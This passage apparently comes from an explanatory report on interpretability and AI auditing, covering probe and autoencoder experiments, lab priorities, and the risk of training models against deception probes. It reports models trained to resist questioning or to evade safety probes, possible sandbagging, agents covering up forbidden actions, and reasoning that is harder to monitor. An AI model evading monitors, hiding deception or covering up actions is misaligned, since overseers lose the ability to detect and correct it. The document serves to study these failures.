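With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

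Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked a second AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes the second model was given only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and this held for prediction models from three companies.

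The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Descriptions from the autoencoder that writes text stated a cause outright for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. The cause of a natural flaw of this kind is something in the prompt, so there is no foreign concept to notice. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which this autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. Such guesses still need confirming, and a tool could help to decide between several plausible ones.

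The experiment has limits as a test of interpretability. It excluded steering and other ways of changing the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the model had to predict. It also covered questions that anyone can answer by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools matter most where no such check exists, for instance when a model may have recognised a test without saying so, but they are also hardest to evaluate in those cases.

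Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, which ordinary training might never do. The AI Security Institute points out that a model that underperformed without being trained to would probably have to reason about when to do so, which might expose it. A high score in an auditing game can therefore overstate or understate how easily natural flaws can be found, and nobody has yet measured the difference.

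### Interpretability in practice

The largest interpretability teams have lowered their aims. Anthropic's team once hoped to break a network down into understandable parts and fully explain how they interact. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

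One reason for the change at Anthropic is that the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators now have incidents to explain, including attacks by AI agents on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and the transcript may not show why a model acted as it did.

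Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on models in use, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. That is consistent with the results above, in which white-box tools sometimes found what queries missed, but not dependably enough for finding nothing to be much evidence that a model has no defects.

### Internal measures as targets

A probe's reading is a proxy for a property such as honesty, just as a test score is a proxy for correctness. Suppose a company trains a model on ordinary tasks and adds a penalty whenever a probe flags deception. Training can lower the penalty equally well by making the model more honest or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects deception.

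The second outcome can happen in practice. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), researchers trained a language model to evade one set of probes, and it could then also evade safety probes not used in its training. Because this training was deliberate, the result does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

An example with invented rates shows how much evidence a company could lose. Suppose that half of all candidate models are deceptive, and that a probe gives an alarm for 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. If the probe gives no alarm, the probability that a model is deceptive falls from 50% to about 9.5%. Suppose the company then trains its models against the probe, which makes none of them more honest but causes the probe to miss 90% of the deceptive ones. The absence of an alarm now lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%.

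The value of the probe's reading depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it discards the model and trains a new one in the same way, without using the reading, the figure for a silent probe stays at 9.5%, however many models it has discarded. The reading loses value when it influences the next model. This can happen without an explicit penalty, if engineers keep adjusting their training methods until the alarms stop.

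A company can keep some probes out of training, as programmers do with held-out tests. *Neural Chameleons* suggests that this protection may be weaker than it looks, because a model that learns to evade some probes may also evade the held-out ones.

Some internal measures may still be harder to evade than a test suite. A model that needs certain information to deceive cannot remove it from its activations and go on deceiving. It could, however, encode the information in a form that existing tools do not detect, and it is unclear how much harder that would be than becoming honest. The cryptographic result on hidden backdoors shows that, in special cases, a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find.

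Training on an internal measure does not always make it unreliable. Natural language autoencoders, for example, were trained directly only to reconstruct activations, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts they produced became more informative as training went on. A text could hardly score well without carrying real information about the activation. A penalty based on a probe has no such safeguard. It is safer to find and remove the cause of an alarm, as a developer could do with the mismatched translations behind the Russian answer. Correcting the data does not reward the model for avoiding alarms, so the monitor's next reading is better evidence of whether the repair worked than it would be after training against the monitor.
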